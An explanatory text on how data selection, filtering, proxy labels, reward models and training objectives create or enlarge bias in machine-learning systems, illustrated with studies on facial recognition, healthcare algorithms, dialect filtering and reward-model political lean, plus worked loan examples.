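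British tests show how much the gap depends on the algorithm and its threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software police were using to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, balanced by sex and ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but the software then missed more of the people who were in the database, finding 98% of the Asian subjects, 91% of the white subjects and 87% of the Black subjects.

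The laboratory also ran the same pictures through the algorithm the government had chosen as a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the algorithm made no errors for any group. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter threshold, for example, the algorithm found 95.3% of the Black men and 90.2% of the Black women. Most of the pictures were sharp and well posed, so the perfect scores may not hold for the security-camera footage police often use. A government *Summary* (2025) of the first test said that operational trials would begin in early 2026, and that trained staff check every suggested match.

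Neither test examined the algorithms' training images, so the results can't show whether more varied data or a better method closed the gap. They do show that large gaps are not inevitable, at least with pictures of this quality.

### Outcomes seen only for those accepted

A lender finds out who repays only among the people to whom it lends. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, illustrate it with a university that sees the grades only of students it has admitted. The chance that a particular kind of record appears in its data is proportional to

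P(outcome | features, group) × P(accepted | features, group) × P(features, group)

In this model, acceptance depends only on features and group. The odds among accepted people with given features are therefore correct, and δ is 1. But the data contains no outcomes for people whose chance of acceptance is zero.

A lender that accepts only strong files, for instance, sees 420 repaid loans and 180 defaults in group A, and 140 and 60 in group B. It has no repayment records for the 240 people with weak files who would also have repaid. The lender that lost the files of group B is in a worse position. Once it refuses everyone in B, it gets no more repayment records from the group, so further lending can't correct its mistake. If it had wrongly approved the whole group, the defaults would soon have revealed the error. Wrongful refusals therefore tend to persist longer than wrongful approvals when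 labels are selective.

The result changes when the person deciding knows something that the dataset omits. Suppose a loan officer interviews the 200 people in group B with weak files and is a fairly good judge of them. The officer accepts 36 of the 60 who would repay and 28 of the 140 who would default. Acceptance now depends on the outcome, through whatever the officer noticed, and δ is 0.6/0.2, or 3. Of the accepted borrowers with weak files, 56% repaid, so a learner trained on these records would lend to everyone in B with a weak file, even though only 30% of them would repay without the interviews to screen them.

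Nobody can tell from the data alone which of these situations produced it, because both lenders' records are correct but cover only the loans they made. To learn what happens with applicants it would normally refuse, a lender has to accept some of them, and some corrections for selection bias do this.

### The blocklist and the dialect detector

Developers of language models also select their data, but they do so deliberately, by filtering text from the web. Dodge and colleagues found that the word blocklist used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) removed a much larger share of African American English than of white-aligned English.

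In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) extended the question to 12 English-language corpora. They used the same automatic detector as Dodge and colleagues, and called the dialect African American Language. The detector flagged 447,032 documents as African American Language in C4 without the blocklist, and 280,604 with it. The blocklist therefore removed 37% of the flagged documents, but less than 8% of the whole corpus.

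The dialect was rare in every corpus. The flagged share was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, 0.007% in the earlier RedPajama corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps text that a classifier rates as educational. Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the US population, a loose benchmark because many speakers of the dialect write online in standard English. Comparing FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb, the larger web corpus it was filtered from, is more informative. About 0.03% of FineWeb was flagged, so the educational filter cut the dialect's share to about a thirtieth.

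All these figures depend on a detector that matched human judgments poorly. Three native speakers of the dialect who had studied linguistics judged 1,054 of the texts it had flagged in C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the detector had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. This share mostly fell as the probability rose, and it was only 23.0% above 0.9. Many of the false alarms were lists of search terms and names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne.

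C4 probably contains even less of the dialect than the counts suggest, though the judges saw only flagged texts and so could not estimate how much the detector had missed. The errors also make the removal rates less certain. If the blocklist removed mostly lists of search terms, for example, a high removal rate would be weak evidence of how it affects people's ordinary writing. But some separate evidence suggests that the blocklist does affect the dialect. Deas and colleagues used another program to look for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found that every one became rarer after filtering.

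The text that survives is often a poor sample of how people speak. Of the C4 texts in which the judges found the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The examples of the dialect in a model's training data can therefore come mainly from song lyrics, advertising and machine-generated text, which might contribute to the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found.

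### Filters for quality

Newer filters are meant to select good writing instead of removing bad words. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, used for GPT-3, LLaMA and many later models. Developers choose a small reference set of text they consider good and train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page, and developers keep the top-scoring fraction.

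A filter with an ideal classifier ranks each kind of document by its share of the reference set divided by its share of the web. Suppose textbook explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, a ratio of 10, while news makes up 20% of both, a ratio of 1. The filter ranks the explanations above the news, although news is twenty times as common in the reference set. A dialect that makes up 0.01% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web has a ratio of 0.1. If the classifier can recognise the dialect, documents in it will tend to rank near the bottom whatever they are about.

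The choice of reference set thus defines what counts as good writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues used a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter to score articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to pass. The scores did not match other plausible measures of quality, such as factual accuracy. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues cite this study in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) as an example of how developers' values enter a model through the choice of reference set.

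Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web texts that their detector confidently assigned to one dialect or the other. Thirteen gave higher scores to the texts in white-aligned English. This result is weaker than it looks because the judges had disagreed most with the detector's confident labels, at least in C4. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which is odd because Wikipedia is mostly in standard English. This may be because lists of musicians' names look more like an encyclopedia than like conversation.

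In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues included transcripts of real conversations between speakers of the dialect, which they didn't need the detector to identify. Eleven of the 16 filters scored these transcripts above both tweets and hip hop lyrics, which suggests that many filters would keep natural speech in the dialect. Such transcripts are rare on the web, however, so developers who want them have to look elsewhere. The experiment included no matching conversations in standard English, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally.

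### What filtering gains, and what the tests omit

Developers filter web text because much of it is spam, broken pages and repeated menus, and models learn more from the same amount of computing when this is removed. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) applied filters for coherence, information and educational quality to about 500 million German web documents, and about 5% passed all three. They then trained one small model on this selection, repeated three to four times, and another on the same total amount of text from a random sample of the unfiltered documents. The model trained on the filtered text averaged 39.24 over six benchmarks, and the other averaged 34.35.

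The milder coherence filter, which removes broken and garbled text, produced more than two-fifths of the gain. It kept about 61% of the documents, and the model trained on a sample of them scored 36.48. Strict filtering can also fail. Another team's selection, which kept 14% of the documents, led to a lower score than the random sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that had rated the documents for that selection.

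Nait Saada and colleagues found similar gains in English. With most of their reference sets, models answered school science questions better when trained on a smaller share of the web. But with some reference sets, models trained on the strictest selections were worse at predicting the reference text than a model trained on the unfiltered web. The filter partly selects text that differs from ordinary web text, and it seems to help mainly by removing noise. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the "quality" it measures is closer to similarity of style or subject.

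How much to filter depends on the data. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping a broad range of material worked better than filtering aggressively for models that handle both images and text.

None of the German or English benchmarks measures how well a model serves speakers of different dialects. They cover abilities such as school science, general knowledge and common sense, and the English ones also test how well a model judges answers. Deas and colleagues note that benchmarks of this kind are unlikely to contain African American Language. A German filter could remove every page in Bavarian, and the six scores might not change. A filtered model might also understand dialects better because it understands language better in general. The experiments can't settle this, but developers who choose filters by such scores would not notice if a model became worse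 at understanding dialects.

Including more text in a dialect doesn't always improve a dataset. The C4 blocklist reduced the share of texts that the three judges considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce, though the judges agreed little about which texts those were. Deas and colleagues also warn that collecting more text without speakers' consent could invade the speakers' privacy, and they cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in standard English. A model may need to understand a dialect without imitating it, and a filter that only keeps or drops documents can't separate those aims.

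### Telling which collection a record came from

A quality filter estimates which of two collections a document came from. Torralba and Efros, Liu and He, and Mansour and Heckel used the same kind of classifier to tell which dataset a picture or text came from. Their classifiers' high scores show that even large, varied datasets differ in detectable ways because of how people made them.

However, the score in such a test is a poor measure of harm. Saleknia and Sabokrou showed that a classifier can succeed largely because of the pictures' original resolution, which may not disadvantage any group.

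The loan example shows the opposite case. Suppose someone picks one of two datasets with equal probability: the full table of 1,600 borrowers, or the 1,480 records that remain after 60% of B's repaid loans disappear. They draw one record from it and ask which dataset it came from. The best strategy is to guess "full" for a repaid loan from group B and "selected" for anything else. This is correct for 200 of the 1,600 full records and 1,400 of the 1,480 selected ones, an average of 53.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. By this test the two datasets are almost indistinguishable, but a lender that learns from the full table accepts half of group B, while one that learns from the selected records accepts nobody from that group.

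## Labels and measurements that stand in for something else

Complete and representative records can still produce a biased model if their labels are wrong, a problem called label bias. A model learns to predict its labels, which often stand in for something nobody measured. In Suresh and Guttag's examples, lenders use credit scores to estimate creditworthiness, colleges use grade averages to measure success, and hospitals use diagnoses to record who has a disease. If doctors miss a disease more often in women than in men, a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate how often women have it compared with men.

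### Health costs in place of illness

The best-documented case comes from American health care, where many health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

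The software did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so someone who checked the predictions against the bills would have found little wrong.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

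The explanation is that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts these costs correctly will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

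The study's most quoted result is that the Black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% without the bias. This figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used illnesses recorded in the year the software was meant to predict, so no real model could have made them all. The simulation therefore measures the size of the gap but doesn't show what a better label would achieve.

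To find that out, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's patients. The models used the same method and still excluded race, but each predicted a different label.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
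| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the patients the model identified. The model then found fewer of the expensive patients and more of the sick ones, so the choice of label depends on what the programme is for. Doctors had the final say over most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

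The software's maker, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that New York regulators had told Optum's parent company to stop using the software or show that there was no problem. In 2020, Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*.

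*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses the study as a test case for a new technique. Using only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, the technique identified which of the three labels would produce the least bias. A hospital could therefore compare candidate labels before paying for a full dataset.

### How wrong labels reverse a decision

Favier and colleagues, whose formula for selection bias multiplies the odds, also give one for label bias. Let r be the chance that a repaid loan appears in the records as a default, and s the chance that a default appears as repaid. For people with the same features in the same group,

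recorded share repaid = (1 − r) × true share repaid + s × true share defaulted

The first term counts good borrowers whose label is right, and the second counts defaulters whose label is wrong. The formula assumes that r and s depend only on the borrower's group.

Suppose that in the loan example group A's labels are correct, but the branches serving group B record a default whenever a payment is a day late. If 30% of group B's good borrowers are late once, then r is 0.3 and s is 0 for group B.

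| Group B | Repaid | Defaulted | Share repaid | Learner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong files, true outcomes | 140 | 60 | 70% | Lend |
| Strong files, as recorded | 98 | 102 | 49% | Refuse |
| Weak files, true outcomes | 60 | 140 | 30% | Refuse |
| Weak files, as recorded | 42 | 158 | 21% | Refuse |

The learner now refuses everyone in group B, although no borrower is missing from the data. The decision changes once r exceeds two in seven, or about 29%. More data of the same kind would not help, because ten times as many borrowers with strong files would still show 980 repaid loans and 1,020 defaults.

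Testing against the recorded labels makes the problem worse. Refusing everyone in B matches those labels for 260 of 400 borrowers (65%), while the old rule of lending to people with strong files matches them for 256 (64%). A lender who picks the rule that scores higher will therefore refuse the whole group. Judged by what borrowers actually did, refusing everyone is right 50% of the time and the old rule is right 70% of the time.

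The wrong labels also distort some fairness measures. The old rule's true positive rate in B still appears to be 70%, but its false positive rate appears to be 39% (102 of 260) instead of 30%, so a fair rule seems to fail equalized odds. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the labels, so an auditor would correctly find that the old rule accepts half of B, whereas the same calculation gave 41% when repaid loans were missing.

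Label errors that affect everyone equally do much less damage. If a clerk flipped 30% of all labels at random, in both directions, strong files would show 58% repaid and weak files 42%, and the learner would keep its old rule. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, cite evidence that neural networks also cope well with random label errors but are sensitive to even modest systematic ones.

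A fixed chance of error describes a bookkeeping rule better than it describes a human judge. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) model a labeller who wants to be accurate but is prejudiced. They assume that the labels are as close to the truth as a given amount of bias allows. When the bias is a departure from demographic parity, their formula multiplies the odds of a good label by a constant for each group, which does most harm in doubtful cases. With a constant of 0.4, people with a 70% chance of deserving a good label get one 48% of the time, and people with a 99% chance still get one 98% of the time. The bookkeeping rule would also affect clear cases, lowering the 99% to 69%.

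The constant works the same way as δ in the formula for selection bias. So if strong files in group B show an unexpectedly low share of repaid loans, the lender can't tell from that share alone whether good records are missing or good borrowers are mislabelled. Jiang and Nachum derive a reweighting correction from their model, and it depends on their assumption about how the labeller behaves.

### Arrests in place of crimes

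Tools that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime usually learn from arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. An arrest depends on both what a person did and where the police were. In Seattle, for example, researchers found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same. Sending patrols to places with more past arrests can widen this difference.

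When arrests stand in for crimes as the label, extra information can make a model worse at predicting crime. Suppose that police make an arrest for one offence in five in a heavily policed district, and for one in ten elsewhere. Two arrests suggest about ten offences there and about twenty elsewhere, so of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed district has probably offended less. But that person is also more likely to be arrested for any new offence. Adding the district to the model may therefore improve its predictions of arrests while making its predictions of crime less accurate.

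Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that a developer should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in their other features, it is linked to the recorded label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. They tried this rule on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. The arrests were real, but they had to simulate the crimes, so the result depended on their assumptions. Leaving out the district helped whenever people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and hurt when they were sufficiently more likely to. The rule is hard to apply in practice because a developer who could check how a feature is linked to the true outcome would already have a better label.

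The health data allowed a firmer test because it includes both costs and illnesses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with only 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients. So even a developer who has only a biased label to train on can reduce the harm by choosing features carefully.

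### Instruments and raters

Measuring devices can also make errors that differ between groups of people. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light the tissue absorbs, but skin pigment absorbs light too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes the result as a systematic racial bias in oxygen readings, which then enter electronic health records.

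Suppose a device reads blood oxygen three points too high for patients with dark skin, and a hospital gives oxygen to anyone with a reading below 92%. A patient whose true level is 90% shows 93% and gets no oxygen. If the hospital also uses the reading to label patients as "low oxygen" or "normal", this patient goes into the training data as normal. A model could learn to correct the reading if it had labels from blood tests and some information about skin colour, but not if the labels come from the faulty reading.

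Using a protected attribute can help the group concerned when the data is less reliable for that group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* studied a disease-risk model that relied on family medical history, which is more often incomplete for Black participants. A recorded "no family history" is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for them, and a model that ignored race underestimated their risk. Black people made up 66.1% of those it placed in the riskier half, and 74.4% when the model took race into account. But adjusting for race can also do harm. A standard formula for kidney function assumed that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people, which could delay their access to transplants. Whether to adjust depends on which measurement is wrong and in which direction.

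Labels made by people can also contain measurement errors. In medical imaging, annotators outline a tumour or skin lesion by hand, and a model learns to draw the same outline. Parikh and colleagues describe evidence that annotators draw the boundary too tightly or too loosely when contrast is low, as it can be on some skin tones. A model that copies this error will still score well, because the same annotators outlined the test images.

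Judgements of language leave more room for prejudice. Sap and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), found that African American English was correlated with offensive labels in widely used collections of tweets labelled for toxicity, and that classifiers trained on these collections reproduced the correlation. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in, which suggests they had been mistaking ordinary features of the dialect for rudeness.

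When real toxicity is rare, harmless tweets mislabeled as toxic can outnumber the toxic ones. If 10% of tweets in a dialect are toxic, and raters catch all of them but also mark 20% of the harmless ones, then 10% + 0.2 × 90%, or 28%, of the tweets are labeled toxic. Nearly two-thirds of a classifier's "toxic" training examples would then be harmless.

### From ratings to rewards

Developers of language models collect human judgements on a large scale during fine-tuning. In a common method, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People can't rate every answer a model will ever produce, so developers use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually a language model itself, with its output changed to a single number. The standard formula for its training links the scores to the raters' choices:

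P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

A rater's recorded choice stands in for "the better answer", so anything else that sways raters also affects the reward model's scores. If they choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the model fits their choices best by giving the longer answer a bonus of about 0.41 points. If raters disliked a dialect, the model would learn to penalize it in the same way. This may be one reason some reward models score African American English lower.

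Further training then makes high-scoring answers more common. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

β sets how strongly the scores count, and ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. When β is 1, an extra point makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

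### A political lean from lessons in fact

Raters have political opinions, and reward models could plausibly learn some of them. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three scored left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then asked whether the lean would disappear if the labels were about facts alone.

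They used four collections of true and false statements: school science, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple statements written by other language models. They paired true statements with false ones and trained reward models to score the true one higher. They built these reward models from three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the political test, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

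In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the reward model gave left-leaning statements a higher average score. The lean usually grew with model size, and it varied by topic. The models trained on facts scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation and the death penalty, and their lean to the left was strongest on labour unions.

Fulay and colleagues searched the training data for political content. They found it in about 2% of the questions about misconceptions and less than 1% of the examples in the other collections, and removed those examples before training. They also checked whether wording could explain the result, for instance because false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more negations. A simple model that counted phrases of up to three words showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so style may explain that part of the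 result. For the other three collections, the simple model's results didn't match those of the larger models.

The political statements are a weaker part of the experiment. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides, and it sometimes put a conservative view in progressive language. Another model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81% of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones an average of only 65% of being conservative. Part of the lean could therefore reflect how well GPT-3.5 imitates each side. The experiment also measured scores rather than a finished chatbot's answers, and it used a mainly American notion of left and right.

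### Where the lean comes from

One explanation for why language models lean left comes from Hagendorff (2025), who argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that developers train models to be harmless and honest, and that both aims favour the left. Avoiding harm and treating people fairly are central to progressive morality, while developers give no comparable weight to conservative values such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Honesty means following the best evidence, which conflicts with denying climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and such denial is more common on the far right. On this view, it is wrong to call the lean a bias, because the model is working as intended.

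The argument, which comes from an opinion piece, plausibly explains why reward models trained on human preferences leaned especially far left on climate change. It fits the models trained on facts less well. Those models had no labels for harm, so only the part about honesty could apply to them, and their lean on climate change was not detectably larger than on the comparison topic. Their strong preference on unions is also hard to explain by honesty. Most of the test statements are about what a government ought to do, which knowing school science does not settle.

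Another possibility is that the models already leaned left before anyone trained them on true and false statements. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined the training data of several open models and found between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with the models' positions, but eight issues are too few to establish a cause. The result also fits poorly with earlier work, cited by Fulay and colleagues, in which pretrained models leaned further right and moved left only after fine-tuning.

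Christian and colleagues provide the best evidence that reward models inherit values from pretraining, although they did not study politics. They took ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and had each score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma tended to prefer words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". An earlier study from 2025 found the same split between two reward models that one developer had trained on identical preference data. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any preference training.

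They then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using the same settings and roughly 77,000 human preferences for each. The gap narrowed early, but it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never closed. About 100,000 pairs from a different collection of preferences removed most of it, but that amount did not close the gap between either family and a third one, Alibaba's Qwen. Single words are a crude measure of values, though the pattern held across 54 versions of the questions.

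In the training formula above, the starting model supplies the old probabilities and also influences the scores. Developers may therefore get a biased reward model even if they collect perfectly balanced ratings, especially if they collect few of them.

The size of any political lean remains uncertain because it depends on the test. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) tested eleven models on questions from an established social survey, with 30 variations of the prompt. It found a considerable left lean in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but also that the popular Political Compass Test exaggerates the lean of some models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and the official texts of real referendums. The models looked more progressive on abstract questions than on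 concrete proposals. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German voting-advice test and found that models' answers aligned most with left-leaning parties, more strongly in larger models. The differences between Llama and Gemma also grew with model size, which is at least compatible with an origin in pretraining.

The explanations can overlap. If reliable reference works and left-leaning opinions share a style or often appear together in pretraining text, a model may learn to treat them as similar. Rewarding true statements would then also raise the scores of left-leaning ones, even if nothing was labeled by politics and the opinions weren't true. Fulay and colleagues' check on phrases would miss this similarity, because a large language model represents much more than short runs of words. One way to test for it would be to train the same models with the labels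 reversed, so that false statements get the higher score. A lean that came from a learned link between true statements and left-leaning opinions should then reverse, while a fixed preference inherited from the starting model should stay.

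## How training enlarges a skew, and how model output passes it on

Training can enlarge a skew that is already in the data, even when every label is right. Most training methods minimise the average error over all records, and a group's weight in that average is its share of the data. In the loan example, group A supplies 1,200 of the 1,600 records, so

average error = 0.75 × error in A + 0.25 × error in B

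Reducing the error in A by one percentage point therefore counts as much as reducing it in B by three. This does harm only when the groups need different rules and the model can't learn a separate rule for each. In the original table, the same rule suits both groups, so the problem doesn't arise.

Suppose that in group B a strong file usually belongs to someone already deep in debt, and a weak file to someone who has never needed to borrow. In this group, 30% of borrowers with strong files repay, compared with 70% of those with weak files. Group A is unchanged. The lender has deleted the group column, so the file is the model's only input.

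| Rule | Correct in A | Correct in B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to strong files | 840 of 1,200 (70%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60% |
| Lend to weak files | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 40% |

Training selects the rule that fits A, which is wrong about most of B. Adding records from B until the groups were equal in size would leave both rules right only half the time. To do better, the model needs a feature that distinguishes the two kinds of borrower. With the group column restored, it would predict correctly for 70% of each group, so deleting the protected attribute causes the harm here.

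*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes the same effect in software that scores the work of students learning English, where training gives less weight to what the model could learn from an underrepresented group. Training the model to do well on the worst-off group, instead of on average, changes those weights.

### Cues from the hospital and the treatment

Minimising average error also rewards any cue that works for most records, whether or not it is related to the task. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals. About 34% of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network could identify the hospital almost perfectly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

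Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps a great deal in predicting pneumonia. A system could ignore the lungs and rank every image from the first hospital above every image from the second. With equal numbers of images from each, it would rank a pneumonia case above a case without pneumonia 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zech's network did learn something about lungs, but it performed clearly worse on X-rays from a third hospital. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as an example of a correlation that holds for only part of the data.

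Signs of earlier treatment can mislead a model in the same way. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model for detecting collapsed lungs ranked patients who had the condition and a tube above healthy ones about 94% of the time, but those who had the condition and no tube only about 77% of the time. The model worked best on people whom doctors had already diagnosed. An average over all patients hides this gap if most of the patients with collapsed lungs in the data have tubes.

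### When models amplify bias

A model amplifies bias when the groups differ more in its predictions than in its training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* defines this as

amplification = gap between groups in the predictions − gap between groups in the data

The loan example in which employers had shut group B out of steady jobs is a case of amplification. In it, 50% of A and 40% of B repay, a gap of 10 points, but the learner lends to 50% of A and 25% of B, a gap of 25 points. The learner widens the gap by 15 points because it turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. It refuses everyone with a 30% chance of repaying, including the 90 people in B with weak files who would repay.

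*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration that training can enlarge a skew. It used pictures labelled with an activity and the person performing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the trained model's cooking predictions on new pictures.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model can identify the cook's sex in half of the pictures and labels those correctly, so 33% of them get the label "man". In the other half, it can use only the activity, so it always predicts "woman", which is the more accurate guess because two-thirds of cooks are women. The label "man" then goes to 0.5 × 33%, or 16.5%, of all the pictures. The real model combined its evidence in a more complicated way, but its training also rewarded guessing the more common sex.

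Only 45.75% of the 212 activities showed amplification. The average amplification across activities was 5 percentage points, and it was 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up at least 70% of the people in the training data.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, criticised the measure for combining two different errors, guessing "woman" because the picture shows cooking and guessing "cooking" because the picture shows a woman. The measure also doesn't account for how common each group is. If 70% of the people in a collection are men, an activity in which 60% are men counts as biased towards men, although men are underrepresented in it. The paper proposed a measure that separates the two errors and includes base rates.

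Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used this newer measure to test when amplification occurs. They sorted small pictures into two arbitrary classes and inverted some of the images to make "groups", which let them set the strength of the bias exactly. At one setting, they inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other. The models did not amplify the bias when inversion was unrelated to class. When inversion determined class completely, the bias could not grow any further, so amplification was zero, or slightly negative if the model could not always recognise inversion. Between these extremes, the models consistently amplified the bias.

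Models amplified the bias heavily early in training when the group was easier to recognise than the class, and dampened it when the class was easier. Medium-sized models amplified it least. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models rely on the easy cue, while large ones have enough capacity to use it in addition to the real evidence. The setting that minimised amplification differed slightly from the one that maximised accuracy, so a developer may have to compromise between the two.

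Subramonian and colleagues analysed a simplified mathematical model of training and found that one model shared by all groups could have a larger gap in error between them than separate models for each group. This could happen even when the groups were the same size and the data contained no misleading cue. Stopping training early, or penalising large weights by the right amount, could reduce the effect.

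Some reported amplification comes from a poor comparison. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in 62 occupations with the model's training images. The gender imbalance seemed to grow by 12.57 percentage points on average. For engineers, the share of women fell from 25% in the training images to 10% in the generated ones.

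But captions tend to mention a person's sex when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned their sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned sex, and among the training pictures of engineers whose captions also left it out, 10% showed women, the same share as in the model's output. When Seshadri and colleagues compared prompts only with similarly worded captions that left out sex, the average amplification fell to 4.35 points. Much of the apparent amplification therefore came from differences between the captions and the prompts, but someone who asks for a picture of an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten.

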